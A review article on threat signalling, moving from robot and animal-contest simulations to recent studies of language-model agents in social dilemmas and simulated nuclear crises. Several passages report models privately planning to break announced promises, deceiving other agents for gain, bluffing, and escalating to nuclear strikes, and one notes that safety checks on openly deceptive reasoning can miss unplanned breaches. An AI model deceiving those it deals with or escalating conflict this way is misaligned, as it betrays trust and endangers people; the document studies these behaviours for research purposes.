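These robots had nothing to gain by bluffing because they worked for the same team, and their designers programmed them to signal truthfully. A robot built to maximise its own laps could back off less than the rule required and so appear to have come further than it had. If both robots did this, they could block each other indefinitely. Mitra and Shell mention a subtler manipulation, in which a robot waits before entering the passage so that it meets its rival at a more favourable point. The experiments show that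 displays can coordinate robots with a common goal, but they don't test whether displays would stay honest among rivals.

### When exaggeration pays

Simulated animals that compete for food have a reason to exaggerate their aggression. *Aggressive Signaling Meets Adaptive Receiving* (de Bourcier and Wheeler, 1995) describes a simulation in which animals searched for food on a flat surface and signalled their aggression to any others in sight. Animals that saw a strong signal were more likely to move away, which left more food for the sender. Touching counted as fighting, and each animal in a fight lost 100 units of energy per time step, more than twice what it gained from a piece of food. Every animal inherited a tendency to exaggerate its aggression by between 0 and 100%.

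When signalling took very little energy, the animals that exaggerated by more than 75% came to dominate in every run. De Bourcier and Wheeler then raised the energy needed to signal a hundredfold. Animals that exaggerated by less than 50% now did best, but some exaggeration was still an advantage. Raising the energy needed much further killed the whole population. Higher energy use could therefore limit bluffing in this simulation, but not eliminate it.

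In a second experiment, the animals also inherited how much weight they gave to other animals' signals, from none to double. The animals that gave signals the most weight did best for most of the run, even though the signals were easy to produce and exaggerated. The animals had no other information about their rivals, and taking threats seriously kept them out of fights.

When signalling took a lot of energy, most animals understated their aggression and their rivals compensated. If an animal signals half its real aggression to a rival that doubles whatever it sees, the rival reacts as it would to a truthful signal taken at face value, but the sender uses only half the energy. Whether a signal misleads therefore depends on both the sender's behaviour and the receiver's interpretation. De Bourcier and Wheeler considered their explanations of these longer runs provisional, because the populations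 were complicated and they had analysed only a few cases in detail.

### Noble's contests

The animals in that simulation differed in aggression. Noble (1998), in *The Evolution of Animal Communication Systems*, asked whether honest signals of fighting ability could evolve from the first movements of an attack, as Tinbergen had proposed for real displays. Each of two simulated animals had a position on a scale from flight to attack. It started in the middle and needed at least four time steps to reach either end, so its rival could see what it was preparing to do. An animal might, for example, threaten its rival by stopping just short of attack.

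The prize was worth 100 points, and an animal was beaten once it had lost 200. Stronger animals did more damage with each time step of attack. Small neural networks controlled the animals, and Noble let a population of 100 evolve for 5,000 generations. He ran the experiment ten times and compared the results with those of two other versions. In one, the animals could not see their rivals' movements, so no signal was possible. In the other, they could perceive a rival's strength directly, as if it had given a signal that nobody could fake.

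Fights to the finish were rare when the animals could perceive strength. Such fights decided 28% of contests when the animals could see only movements, and 43.5% when they could see nothing. Noble nonetheless concluded that reliable signals of fighting ability had not evolved. If the movements had become signals of strength, unequal pairs should have stopped fighting, leaving mostly fights between well-matched animals. But well-matched animals accounted for about 37% of fights when movements were visible and 36% when they were not. In a shorter account with slightly different figures, Noble's *Tough guys don't dance*, the fall in fighting when movements were visible was not statistically significant.

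The weakest animals opened with an aggressive movement about a third of the time, and some of them won the prize. Yet weak animals won about as often when their rivals couldn't see their movements, so these wins don't show that the bluffs fooled anyone. When movements were visible, the average animal lost energy in each contest and would have done better to run away every time. A population that always ran away would not have been stable either, because an animal that waited for its rival to leave would have won every prize.

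Noble treated the result as evidence against Enquist's and Hurd's models, in which signals that take no effort to produce can honestly show strength. The basic simulation may not have been a fair test of them. Enquist's model, which Hurd extended, requires that a strong rival's attack harm a weak animal much more than a fight with another weak animal would. Noble ended each contest once an animal had lost 200 points, so a weak animal that fought until it was beaten lost about as much to a weak rival as to a strong one. He described this limit as regrettable and artificial. The simulation shows that letting rivals watch each other prepare to attack isn't always enough for honest signals to evolve, but it leaves open whether they can evolve where strong opponents are much more dangerous.

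### Signalling what an agent will do

Scheutz and Schermerhorn (2003), in *The Role of Social Control Systems in Conflict Resolution*, tested whether agents benefit from reading honest displays. Their simulated agents searched for food, and when two met, each had a certain probability of staying to fight. If both stayed, both lost energy and the contest went another round. Some agents ignored their rival's probability. Others could see it, and became more willing to stay if their own was higher and less willing if it was lower.

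Scheutz and Schermerhorn (2004), in *The Role of Signaling Action Tendencies in Conflict Resolution*, give a formula for this adjustment. If an agent's own probability is P and its rival displays O, the new probability is

P + (1 − P)(P − O)/P when P is higher than O, and

P − P(O − P)/O when P is lower.

Suppose one agent has a 0.8 probability of staying at the food and the other has a 0.4 probability. If they ignore each other, there is a 32% chance that both stay and a 12% chance that both leave. If each adjusts to the other, their probabilities of staying become 0.9 and 0.2. The chance that both stay falls to 18% and the chance that both leave falls to 8%, so the chance that exactly one leaves rises from 56% to 74%.

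In the 2003 experiment, Scheutz and Schermerhorn ran 40 contests, each between 20 agents that read displays and 20 that ignored them. On average, 31 readers and 19 non-readers were alive at the end, but readers outnumbered non-readers in only 24 of the 40 runs. When each type had the environment to itself, about the same number survived. Agents that always fought had about a third as many survivors.

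These displays were truthful, but the later experiments added agents that lied about their intentions. Scheutz and Schermerhorn found that reading displays was still generally useful, but that agents that decided partly at random sometimes did better than agents that always followed the displays, particularly against liars. An agent that always leaves when its rival displays a higher probability is easy to exploit, because a liar can always display a higher one. If the agent sometimes stays, the liar risks a fight.

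Following truthful displays completely settles every dispute in one round, but it also means that the agent with the highest probability always wins, much like the higher-ranked robot in the passage. In *Cross-level Interactions Between Conflict Resolution and Survival Games*, Scheutz solved this by making agents more willing to stay after a loss and less willing after a win, so that they roughly took turns. Agents that took turns and paid strict attention to displays drove every competing type to extinction.

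How agents searched for food also mattered in the same simulations. Agents that ignored displays could beat nearly all the types that read them if they avoided their own kind while searching and sought out the others. The exception was the type that both followed displays and took turns.

### Do displays help more when fights are dangerous?

In *The degree of potential damage in agonistic contests*, Lowe, Nehaniv and colleagues (2005) at the University of Hertfordshire tested whether the effect of displays depends on how much damage evolving agents can do to each other. Agents behaved aggressively more often when they could do little damage, as the Hawk-Dove game predicts. Ritualised displays tended to reduce both aggressive approaches and deaths when potential damage was low or high, but increased both when it was intermediate. A designer therefore cannot assume that a display that works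 at one level of danger will work at another.

### Common and conflicting interests

Noble also studied signalling in a simpler simulation, which helps to explain why displays worked so much better for Vaughan's robots than for Noble's own simulated animals. A sender knows something that a receiver does not, such as whether there is food nearby, and can send a signal at some loss to itself. The receiver then decides whether to respond. Reliable communication evolved only when both gained from a correct response. If the receiver's gain was small, senders took a larger loss than necessary, because receivers responded only to those that did.

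One variation is closer to a threat. Weak and strong contestants both want their rivals to retreat, but a rival wants to retreat only from a strong opponent. When Noble similarly made senders benefit from every response, communication almost completely broke down. It largely recovered when a misleading signal carried five times the penalty of an honest one. This fits Grafen's condition that a given signal must burden a weak sender more than a strong one. The robots needed no such penalty because they had no reason to mislead each other.

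*Cheap talk when interests conflict* presents a model in which honest signals that take little effort to produce can evolve despite conflicting interests, if the same individuals meet repeatedly. Noble's contests instead paired animals at random, and the animals couldn't recognise a rival that had bluffed before.

All these experiments date from 1995 to 2012, and most of the agents followed fixed rules or changed only over generations, so the results can't confirm that agents that learn from experience would behave the same way. When Noble made receivers evolve about ten times more slowly than before in another variation, senders evolved signals that benefited themselves at the receivers' expense. A learning agent might gain a similar advantage if it could invent new threats faster than its rivals learned to discount them.

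## Do language-model agents do what they announce?

The robots and simulated animals could display only what their designers had built in, such as a number or a movement. An agent built on a language model can write any threat or promise in ordinary sentences, with almost no effort. A rival has reason to react only if these announcements carry information about what the agent will do next. Even false announcements can do so, since an agent that always did the opposite of what it announced would be as predictable as an honest one. But if an agent sent the same message before every action, the message would not help a rival predict which action was coming.

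### Plans, announcements and actions

The most detailed test is *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which used OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. Groups of five agents played six games for ten rounds each. In every round, each agent wrote a private plan, announced an intended action to the others, and chose what to do after seeing all the announcements. Agents were instructed to maximise their own outcomes and were free to depart from their announcements. After each round, they saw what everyone had done and rated how much they trusted each other. Shi and colleagues ran 126 combinations of game and group 20 times each, about 126,000 decisions in total.

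When all five agents used the same model, they broke their announcements this often:

| Game | Dilemma | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma | Diners split the bill equally, so each gains by ordering the expensive dish | 97% | 27% | 98% |
| El Farol Bar | Going out pays only if fewer than half the group goes | 49% | 37% | 99% |
| Tragedy of the Commons | Each wants a large catch, but overfishing leaves everyone with nothing | 74% | 54% | 10% |
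| Volunteer's Dilemma | Everyone loses unless somebody gives up a small reward | 29% | 62% | 66% |
| Public Goods | A contribution helps the group but leaves the contributor worse off | 26% | 20% | 88% |
| Weakest Link | The lowest effort in the group determines everyone's reward | 15% | 0% | 25% |

Each model's honesty varied greatly from game to game, so a rival could not rely on a model's general reputation for keeping its word.

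In about four-fifths of the broken announcements in these groups, the agent had already planned the breach privately. For example, an agent would plan to order the expensive dish, announce the cheap one, and then order as planned. The main exception was GPT-5.2 in the Volunteer's Dilemma, which had planned fewer than 5% of its breaches and usually changed course after the announcements. Shi and colleagues caution that the models wrote these plans on request, so the plans may not show how a model reached its decision.

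GPT-5.2 and Llama agents broke their announcements at similar rates in the Diner's Dilemma, but in opposite directions. In this game, five diners split the bill equally. The expensive dish gives 10 points of enjoyment and adds 8 to the bill, while the cheap one gives 5 and adds 2. Ordering the expensive dish therefore gives a diner 5 more points of enjoyment and raises its own share by only 1.2. But each diner earns 2 points if everyone orders the expensive dish and 3 if everyone orders the cheap one. GPT-5.2 agents announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one. Llama agents announced the expensive dish and ordered the cheap one, which amounts to an empty threat that left the whole group better off. The other diners could learn little from either model's announcements, because these hardly ever varied.

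Claude agents ordered the expensive dish throughout. In the first round they all announced the cheap one, but from the second round they usually announced their real orders. Their average trust in each other rose from 1.0 to 2.9 on a five-point scale, although their earnings stayed at 2. The agents seem to have trusted each other more because they had become more predictable, though no more generous.

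### When different models meet

Payoffs were unequal when a lone Llama agent played the Diner's Dilemma with other models. With four GPT-5.2 agents, it earned 0.82 points a round and they earned 2.37 each. With four Claude agents, it earned 0.02 and they earned 2.62 each. These gaps appeared in the first round and lasted for all ten. The Llama agent did even worse when it spoke last and already knew every other announcement. But when Claude and GPT-5.2 agents played together, they earned about 2 points each. Both usually lied in the first round, and by the fourth both were truthfully announcing that they would order the expensive dish.

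Shi and colleagues attribute the gaps to how the models interpret announcements. In their view, Llama treats an announcement as a binding commitment, so it orders the cheap dish when the others say they will. GPT-5.2 and Claude treat announcements as cheap talk and order the expensive dish anyway. The Llama agent then pays a fifth of a bill that the others' orders have increased.

The evidence for this explanation is mixed. Llama agents playing among themselves ordered the cheap dish even though nearly all of them had announced the expensive one, so they may be inclined to order the cheap dish whatever the others say. In the group with four Claude agents, the Claude agents' orders matched the Llama agent's announcements 80% of the time, while the Llama agent's orders matched the Claude agents' announcements only 55% of the time. When two Llama agents joined three GPT-5.2 agents, the Llama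 agents earned more. All 126 combinations included announcements, so the experiment can't separate how a model interprets announcements from how readily it cooperates.

The El Farol Bar game comes closer to a contest over a resource. Each of five agents either goes to the bar or stays at home. Those who go gain 10 points each if no more than two go, and lose 5 each if three or more do. Staying at home scores zero. An agent that announces it will go in effect claims a place, and the others should stay away if they believe enough such claims. Llama agents playing among themselves nearly always announced that they would go and then stayed at home, so they scored almost nothing.

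A lone Claude agent among four Llama agents earned 7.40 points a round, which means it went to the bar in roughly three-quarters of the rounds, so the Llama agents' bluffs mostly failed to keep it away. In the same position, a GPT-5.2 agent earned only 1.30, so it usually stayed home when it could have gone safely. The bluffs may have deterred it, or it may have been cautious anyway. These large differences appear in the detailed results of Shi and colleagues, although they describe the payoff gaps in this game as minimal.

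### Promises broken for gain

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), a companion study by Shi, Zhang and colleagues, examined who benefits when a model breaks a promise. It tested nine models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and versions of DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen. It used the same six games, but each model played only once, in groups of three to five. The researchers assigned the models' announcements so that every model faced the same choices.

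The models broke 56.6% of the promises on average, with rates ranging from 29% for the smaller Qwen model to 68% for Gemini 3 Flash. They broke a promise 73% of the time when they could gain without making the group worse off, but only 38% of the time when their gain would harm the group.

Another model, GPT-5.1, rated the explanations for 20,428 broken promises. Most models usually gave no sign of noticing that they were breaking a promise. *When Agents Lie* found instead that agents plan their breaches, but its agents had to write down both what they would say and what they would do. Here the models received an announcement that someone else had chosen, and may have treated it as background information. Their explanations were also brief and may have left things out.

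An agent may threaten an attack it never intends to carry out, or it may threaten sincerely and then choose its next action without considering the threat. Either breach weakens the threat. Shi and colleagues warn that safety measures aimed at openly deceptive reasoning would miss the second kind.

### Free messages in a game like Hawk-Dove

Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, compared play with and without messages in 19,200 pairs of agents. The agents ran on four small open models with 7 to 9 billion weights: Qwen 2.5, Falcon 3, Granite 3.3 and Gemma 2. Each pair played one of four games for ten rounds, and in half the runs each agent sent the other a one-sentence message before choosing.

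One of the games, Snowdrift, has the same structure as Hawk-Dove. Each agent chooses A, which corresponds to Dove, or B, which corresponds to Hawk. If both choose A, they get 3 points each, and if both choose B, they get nothing. If they choose differently, the one that chose B gets 5 and the other gets 1.

If p is the chance that a rival chooses B, A earns 3 − 2p on average and B earns 5 − 5p. These payoffs are equal when p is two-thirds, which gives the stable mix in the table.

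| | Stable mix in theory | Agents without messages | Agents with messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose A | 11% | 48% | 75% |
| One chooses A, the other B | 44% | 27% | 18% |
| Both choose B | 44% | 25% | 6% |
| Average payoff | 1.67 | 2.25 | 2.81 |

Messages made the worst outcome three-quarters less common, mostly by leading both agents to hold back. This does not appear to be deterrence, because a successful threat would let one agent take the 5 points while the other gave way, and that outcome also became less common. The agents' restraint would be easy to exploit. Agents with messages held back (chose A) 84% of the time, and against such opponents an agent that always chose B would average 4.2 points, compared with 2.7 for one that always chose A.

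Much of the improvement came because messages largely stopped some models from switching actions every round. Without messages, nearly all the Qwen pairs and most of the Granite pairs did this, usually together, so they alternated between both choosing A and both choosing B. With messages, Qwen's average payoff rose from 1.70 to 2.92. Falcon and Gemma did not switch this way even without messages, and their payoffs rose by only 2% and 4%.

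The content of the messages explains only part of the effect. Lorè and colleagues replayed decisions from all four games with irrelevant statements, such as "The sky is blue," in place of the partner's message. These statements steadied Falcon's play about as much as the real messages did, and Qwen's a little over half as much. The researchers did not measure whether agents did what their messages said, so the results show that messages can change play, but not whether the messages were truthful.

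### Messages made only of numbers

A threat display doesn't need words. In *When Numbers Start Talking*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could also signal without them. They ran 26,880 games with GPT-4o, Mistral Large, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3, telling each agent to be either cooperative or selfish. In some conditions, agents could send only a sequence of ten numbers with no agreed meaning.

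The agents mostly sent numbers from the game's payoffs. In Snowdrift, which had the same payoffs as above, the most common exchange between a cooperative and a selfish GPT-4o agent appeared in 18 of 50 single-round games. The cooperative agent sent ten 3s, the reward for cooperating together, and then cooperated. The selfish agent sent ten 5s, the reward for exploiting a cooperator, and then refused to cooperate. The agents' assigned personalities determined the outcome, and GPT-4o agents played single-round Snowdrift in much the same way with or without messages, so the exchange only resembles a threat followed by a retreat.

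In Stag Hunt, where two hunters do best if both go after the larger animal, a similar exchange of 4s and 3s was equally common. The cooperative agent then cooperated nine times and defected nine times, so the numbers did not predict its choice.

Receivers did react to the numbers in some way. Buscemi and colleagues tested whether an agent's choice was statistically related to the number it had received most often. In single-round games, they found a relationship in 21 of 60 testable combinations of model, game, personality and number format, but in none of 53 when a computer program generated the numbers at random. However, the relationship was about as common when the agents had only been told to write random numbers, so a reaction to a message is poor evidence that the sender meant anything by it.

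The direction of the effect also depended on the model. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither betrays than if both do, selfish Claude Haiku agents cooperated 2% of the time after exchanging words and 53% after exchanging decimal numbers. Selfish GPT-4o agents never cooperated without messages but cooperated 14% of the time after exchanging words.

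### When free messages help

Differences in incentives explain much of this. An announcement is most believable when the sender would want to carry it out if others believed it, and would not want them to believe it if the sender planned to do something else. A promise to order the cheap dish meets neither condition, because the sender does better by ordering the expensive one whatever the others do, and gains if the promise persuades them to order the cheap one.

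A threat to choose B in Snowdrift meets only the first condition. If the rival believes the threat, it will choose A, and B is then the sender's best reply. But an agent that intends to yield would also gain by sending the threat, as a bluffing animal would. Sending the message doesn't reduce the sender's payoff, so bluffing carries no penalty unless the receiver can impose one later.

*Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) shows how much the receiver's ability to respond matters. All the agents ran on one model, Gemma 3 with 12 billion weights, and some were instructed to deceive. They played 30-round games of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which the computer reversed one action in ten at random, so an agent could betray its partner by accident. Agents not told to deceive broke either none or about 1% of their promises to cooperate,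 depending on their assigned personality. Messages helped them recover from accidents. After both players had defected, a neutral agent had a 22% chance of returning to cooperation with messages, compared with 9% without. Deceptive agents broke 84% of their promises, but their partners could respond by refusing to cooperate, and both scored poorly.

The same kind of deception also benefited the deceiver in a game with a shared resource. Four agents could each either harvest apples or do the cleaning that kept the supply going. A deceptive agent among three benevolent ones earned 3.76 points a round without messages. With messages, it earned 7.13, and the others' average fell from 2.14 to 1.38. The others could not exclude the deceiver from the harvest without giving up the resource themselves.

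Agents may also behave better simply because they expect to communicate. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026), pairs of agents chose each period whether to attack, which ended the game, or do nothing. The agents ran on GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini and versions of Claude Sonnet and Gemini. Allowing messages reduced the share of games that ended in an attack from 65% to 42.5%, with 80 games in each condition. But nearly all the attacks came in the first period, and agents couldn't read each other's messages until the second, so most of the reduction can't have come from anything a rival wrote.

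Threats in richer games seem no more reliable. In *Age of LLM* (2026), a war game between two models, about 28% of the losing side's final messages contained threats or boasts, while the models announced only 22% of their attacks. In the simulated nuclear crises of *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), GPT-5.2 often did not act on its threats.

GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 are the newest models in the four main studies, and developers have since released more capable ones. *Four Bridges* (2026) tested several of these, including Claude Sonnet 5 and versions of GPT-5.6, in a game where only some agents know which room is deadly. The informed agents behaved deceptively in 59% to 100% of runs with Claude models and 6% to 90% with GPT models, depending on the version. They lied about a fact, so these results don't show whether the newer models would carry out a threat. The agents in both studies by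 Shi and colleagues had instructions to maximise their own payoffs. An agent whose principal told it to treat every announcement as binding might behave quite differently, and Shi and colleagues recommend testing such explicit instructions.

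## Do threats between language-model agents deter?

Deterrence depends on how the rival responds, so an agent could carry out every threat it made and still deter nobody. The most detailed study of that response is *AI Arms and Influence*, a February 2026 paper by Kenneth Payne of King's College London that describes a simulated nuclear crisis. In each game, two models played the leaders of rival states. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair met six times and each model played a copy of itself once, making 21 games and 329 turns in total.

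### A simulated nuclear crisis

One state had more nuclear warheads and better technology, and the other had a much larger army. On each turn, a leader chose one of 30 actions. Eight were concessions, such as a partial withdrawal or complete surrender. The others ranged from returning all forces to their starting positions, through sanctions and conventional attacks, to a nuclear attack on the rival's cities. The models saw only descriptions of the actions, not the scores Payne gave them. A full-scale conventional assault scored 80, a nuclear threat against the rival's forces 350, a limited nuclear strike 450 and all-out nuclear war 1,000.

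Before acting, each model assessed its rival and predicted the rival's next move. It then announced an action and chose one, which could differ from the one it had announced. Both sides acted at the same time. Territory shifted towards the side that had chosen the higher action, and more of it shifted when the gap between the two actions was wider. A lead of five points won the game outright.

Overall, the models' actions matched their announcements about 70% of the time, counting anything within 50 points on the scale as a match. The models differed in how often they kept their word, and in when they won:

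| Model | Action matched announcement | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72% | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 75% | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

Threats seldom made a rival de-escalate. Payne examined 268 nuclear-level actions, which ranged from announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration to using them. The rival de-escalated after 25% of them. It also de-escalated after 77 of 285 explicit threats of the form "if you do this, I will do that" (27%). GPT-5.2 made 241 of these explicit threats and often failed to back them up, while Claude usually backed up its 34, but their success rates were almost the same, at 27% and 29%.

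No model chose any of the eight concessions. The mildest action any model took was to return forces to their starting positions, which accounted for about 7% of choices. In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side reached the level of a limited nuclear strike or higher.

### Did the threats really fail?

Payne concluded that nuclear threats rarely deter, but his measure misses some cases in which they might have. If a leader threatened to retaliate against any further advance and the rival stayed where it was, the threat may have worked, but Payne counted it among the 208 failures because the rival had not de-escalated. Cant and Young had the same difficulty with animals, whose successful threats leave nothing to observe.

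The 25% figure also has no baseline. Payne does not report how often rivals stepped down after conventional actions, and every game included announcements. The rate without threats could therefore be higher or lower than 25%.

A small share of the 268 actions were attacks rather than displays. Payne gives the success rate for actions at or above a limited strike as 18% in one place and 14% in another. The 14% is 4 cases out of 28, and the 18% may be 5 out of the same 28. If so, about 26% of the milder nuclear actions, such as test explosions and moving weapons forward, led the rival to step down. Displays would then have done slightly better than attacks, but there were so few attacks that the difference could easily be chance.

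The announcements themselves had little chance to deter rivals. An agent gave up nothing by sending one, and rivals saw it only on the next turn, together with the action the sender had actually taken. An announcement therefore couldn't warn rivals about that action and could only help them judge whether to believe the sender later.

Each leader also received an estimate of both sides' military strength every turn, so neither had to prove its capability. This could have settled disputes early, as it did in Noble's simulation when animals could perceive each other's strength directly. But Payne gave one state the stronger nuclear force and the other the stronger army, so neither was clearly weaker. Evenly matched animals also tend to fight.

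### The price of backing down

A stag that walks away from a roaring contest loses some females but keeps his health. The leaders in Payne's game had no comparable option. A leader that made a concession while its rival attacked lost at least as much territory as one that returned its forces to their starting positions, because conceding widened the gap between its action and its rival's. Fighting wore down both armies, but territory decided the winner. The game treated all-out nuclear war as mutual destruction only if both sides chose it on the same turn.

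Maynard Smith and Price had considered a similar case, in which attacking is the best strategy because an animal loses as much by retreating as by getting injured. The models couldn't see the numerical scale, but they saw the result of every turn and could learn that restraint lost ground. Their refusal to concede is therefore weak evidence of how they would behave if retreat were safe.

The stories that came with the games also gave the agents reasons not to back down. In one, allies would desert either leader who backed down. In another, defeat would mean the end of the leaders' government and their imprisonment or execution. In a third, whoever struck first would probably survive and whoever hesitated would face annihilation. An agent that takes such a story seriously resembles an animal with no later chance to breed, which has little reason to avoid a dangerous fight.

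Payne anticipated the objection that the models were only acting out Cold War roles. He replied that each model played both leaders and behaved in its characteristic way in either role. This makes it unlikely that one model seemed aggressive merely because it had the more aggressive role, but it doesn't remove the pressure to avoid looking weak, which both roles shared.

The rules and stories don't fully explain how far the models escalate. When GPT-5.2 played itself in the story about deserting allies, the game lasted all 40 turns and neither side went further than announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons, even though one side slowly lost territory throughout. In the same story, Claude and Gemini escalated to threatening a nuclear attack on cities within 16 turns.

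### Accidents that looked like choices

Payne also gave every nuclear-level action a 5% to 15% chance of accidentally escalating by one to three steps. The leader who took the action learned that the escalation was an accident, but its rival did not. A nuclear threat was one step below a limited nuclear strike, so an accident could turn a threat into an attack.

Accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games. The models could have told their rivals that an escalation was unintended, and their instructions prompted them to consider it, but none did. Rivals treated the accidents as deliberate. This was reasonable in one respect, since a leader that escalated on purpose would also have gained by calling it an accident.

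All-out nuclear war broke out three times, and only Gemini chose it. In the other two cases, accidents raised GPT-5.2's choices of 725 and 950 to 1,000. In the 725 case, GPT-5.2 had announced 725 on the last turn of the game and meant to do exactly that. Payne nevertheless lists the case as an announcement of 725 and an action of 1,000, and makes it his main example of GPT-5.2 exploiting its reputation for empty threats.

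Accidents were too rare to explain most of the gaps between announced and actual actions. Claude's actions below 200 on the scale matched its announcements 84% of the time, but when it took an action between 200 and 500, it had announced a milder one 70% of the time. Payne reads this as a strategy of building trust while little was at stake and exploiting it later, but a model that changed its plans more often in a severe crisis would produce similar numbers. If Payne grouped turns by what the model did, that could also explain part of the pattern, because the most aggressive groups would contain many turns on which the model did more than it had announced.

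### Does credibility speed up conflict?

Payne claims that conflict can accelerate when each side believes the other's threats. He bases this mainly on the game between two copies of Claude, which rated each other as highly credible. They used nuclear weapons by the fourth turn, and one had won by the seventh.

The two copies of GPT-5.2 also found each other credible, but their game lasted 40 turns. The copies of Gemini distrusted each other, and their game reached the nuclear level on the first turn, sooner than the other two, and ended in nine. The games also used different stories, with Claude's about a rising power challenging a declining one, GPT-5.2's about alliances, and Gemini's about a race for minerals with a deadline. Because both the model and the story changed from game to game, these results can't show what effect credibility has.

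The games do suggest that a truthful signal of great strength is little use to an agent whose rivals don't expect it to fight. GPT-5.2 had earned a reputation for restraint in the games without a deadline, and its opponents learned that they could escalate safely, much as if they had probed and found a Mouse in the 1973 simulation. GPT-5.2 lost even when it controlled 57% of the two sides' combined nuclear power.

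### When messages kept the peace

Chupilkin found fewer attacks when pairs of agents could send public messages. This may not contradict Payne, because almost all the difference arose in the first period, before agents could read any messages. After a peaceful first period, agents almost always remained peaceful, whether or not they could send messages. Without messages, 29 of the 80 games had a peaceful first period, and 28 of those remained peaceful to the end. With messages, 47 did, and 46 of those remained peaceful.

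The prospect of messages seems to have changed the opening move instead. About half the agents attacked at some point in games without messages, compared with a quarter in games with them. The number of games in which both agents attacked at once fell from 27 to 7, while the number with a single attacker went from 25 to 27. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini attacked much less often in games with messages, GPT-5 attacked only slightly less often, and Claude Sonnet attacked in neither condition.

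The two studies differ in what the agents could gain from peace. Chupilkin told his agents that lasting restraint was better for both than a mutual attack, so they had a common interest that messages could support. In Payne's game, one side's territorial gains were the other's losses. The messages differed accordingly, with Chupilkin's agents mostly offering reassurance. GPT-5 proposed that each side give a turn's notice before attacking, and Claude Sonnet wrote about trust and partnership. Some GPT-5 agents announced that they were attacking, but the game ended immediately, so the rival had no chance to back down.

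Chupilkin's game also had no safe retreat. An agent that did nothing while its rival attacked got the worst possible outcome, so the best reply to an expected attack was to attack as well. In Hawk-Dove, the best reply to a Hawk is to retreat, so a believable threat can win the prize, whereas in Chupilkin's game it could only provoke a first strike. His results suggest that agents behave more peacefully when they expect to communicate, but don't show whether threats deter.

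### Deadlines

The three models' results reversed when Payne's games had a deadline. Claude won all six of its games against the other models without a deadline but lost four of six with one. GPT-5.2 lost all four without a deadline and won six of eight with one. It reached the level of a limited nuclear strike in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. When it was behind on the final turn of the race for minerals, it noted that "there is no future turn to recover", ordered a limited nuclear strike and won.

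Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the stories, because the games with deadlines often also threatened the leaders with annihilation or overthrow. Chupilkin's experiment isolates the effect of a deadline better. None of his games could last more than ten periods, but in most conditions he told the agents only that the number was unknown. When he told them that there would be exactly ten, all 80 games ended in an attack, 60 of them in the first period. Even Claude Sonnet, which had never attacked in the ordinary two-agent game, took part in an attack every time.

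The agents' explanations often followed a standard argument from game theory. In the last period nobody can retaliate, so each agent should attack. If both will attack in the last period, neither gains by holding back in the ninth, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. A simpler version applies to animals, because Enquist and Leimar's condition for fatal fighting depends on how much an animal could still gain after the present contest, which is nothing in a known final round.

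Some models cooperate even when they know which round is the last. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models on 38 games, including several ten-round games in which each player gains by exploiting the other. The models knew the number of rounds in advance. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 54% of the time in the ninth round and never in the tenth, as an agent would if only the fear of retaliation had restrained it. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round, so the threat of retaliation can't explain all of its restraint. GPT-5 Nano almost never cooperated in any round.

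Some models in these games also punished exploitation. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 93% of the time after an opponent had cooperated, but only 4.5% of the time after an opponent had exploited it. Gemini 3 Flash cooperated 0.3% of the time after being exploited. Both resemble the Retaliators in Maynard Smith and Price's model, whose retaliation deters escalated fighting. Llama 3.3 cooperated slightly more often after being exploited than after an opponent had cooperated, so an opponent would have had no reason to expect punishment. The estimates for the larger models are rough, because Affonso ran them once in each combination of game and opponent, and only against simple programs with fixed strategies.

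### Chicken

In the study of human conflict, Hawk-Dove is called Chicken. Two drivers speed towards each other, and each can swerve (Dove) or go straight (Hawk). A driver who swerves while the other goes straight loses face, but if neither swerves they crash, which is the worst result for both.

The Hawk-Dove model predicts that drivers in a game of Chicken will swerve more often when a crash would be worse. Affonso's 38 games included an ordinary version of Chicken and one with a worse crash, so they could test whether language models do this.

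The published analysis doesn't answer this, because it doesn't compare the two versions. It gives each model a single risk-taking index, based on how often the model chose the risky option in Chicken. The index was below 0.09 in 20 of the 25 models, so those models swerved more than nine times out of ten. A crash with a worse payoff could make them only slightly more cautious. Affonso has released the data on every decision, so other researchers could still make the comparison.

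Such caution resembles the restraint of Doves, but it isn't stable, because a driver who always went straight would win more than 90% of rounds against one of these models and rarely crash. Affonso attributes the caution to training that penalises extreme outputs. If that is right, the models would yield even to a rival that had made no threat, so we could learn nothing about deterrence from their yielding.

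Most models avoided a crash in Chicken, while nearly every game of Payne's nuclear crisis went at least as far as a limited nuclear strike. The rules could explain much of this difference, since in Chicken a collision hurts both sides and swerving is comparatively safe. But the studies also differ in their models, roles and number of options. A direct test of threats would have agents play Chicken with and without messages, vary the penalty for a crash, and record how often a threat made the other agent swerve.

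### Can instructions reduce escalation?

Language models had escalated in wargames before Payne's study. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0, each run eight simulated countries for 14 days. Every model showed some initial escalation, and its timing followed no predictable pattern. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that violent actions were still less common than peaceful ones and that nuclear strikes were rare outliers. The model that escalated most was a version of GPT-4 that had not been trained on human feedback, a process in which developers reward the answers people prefer.

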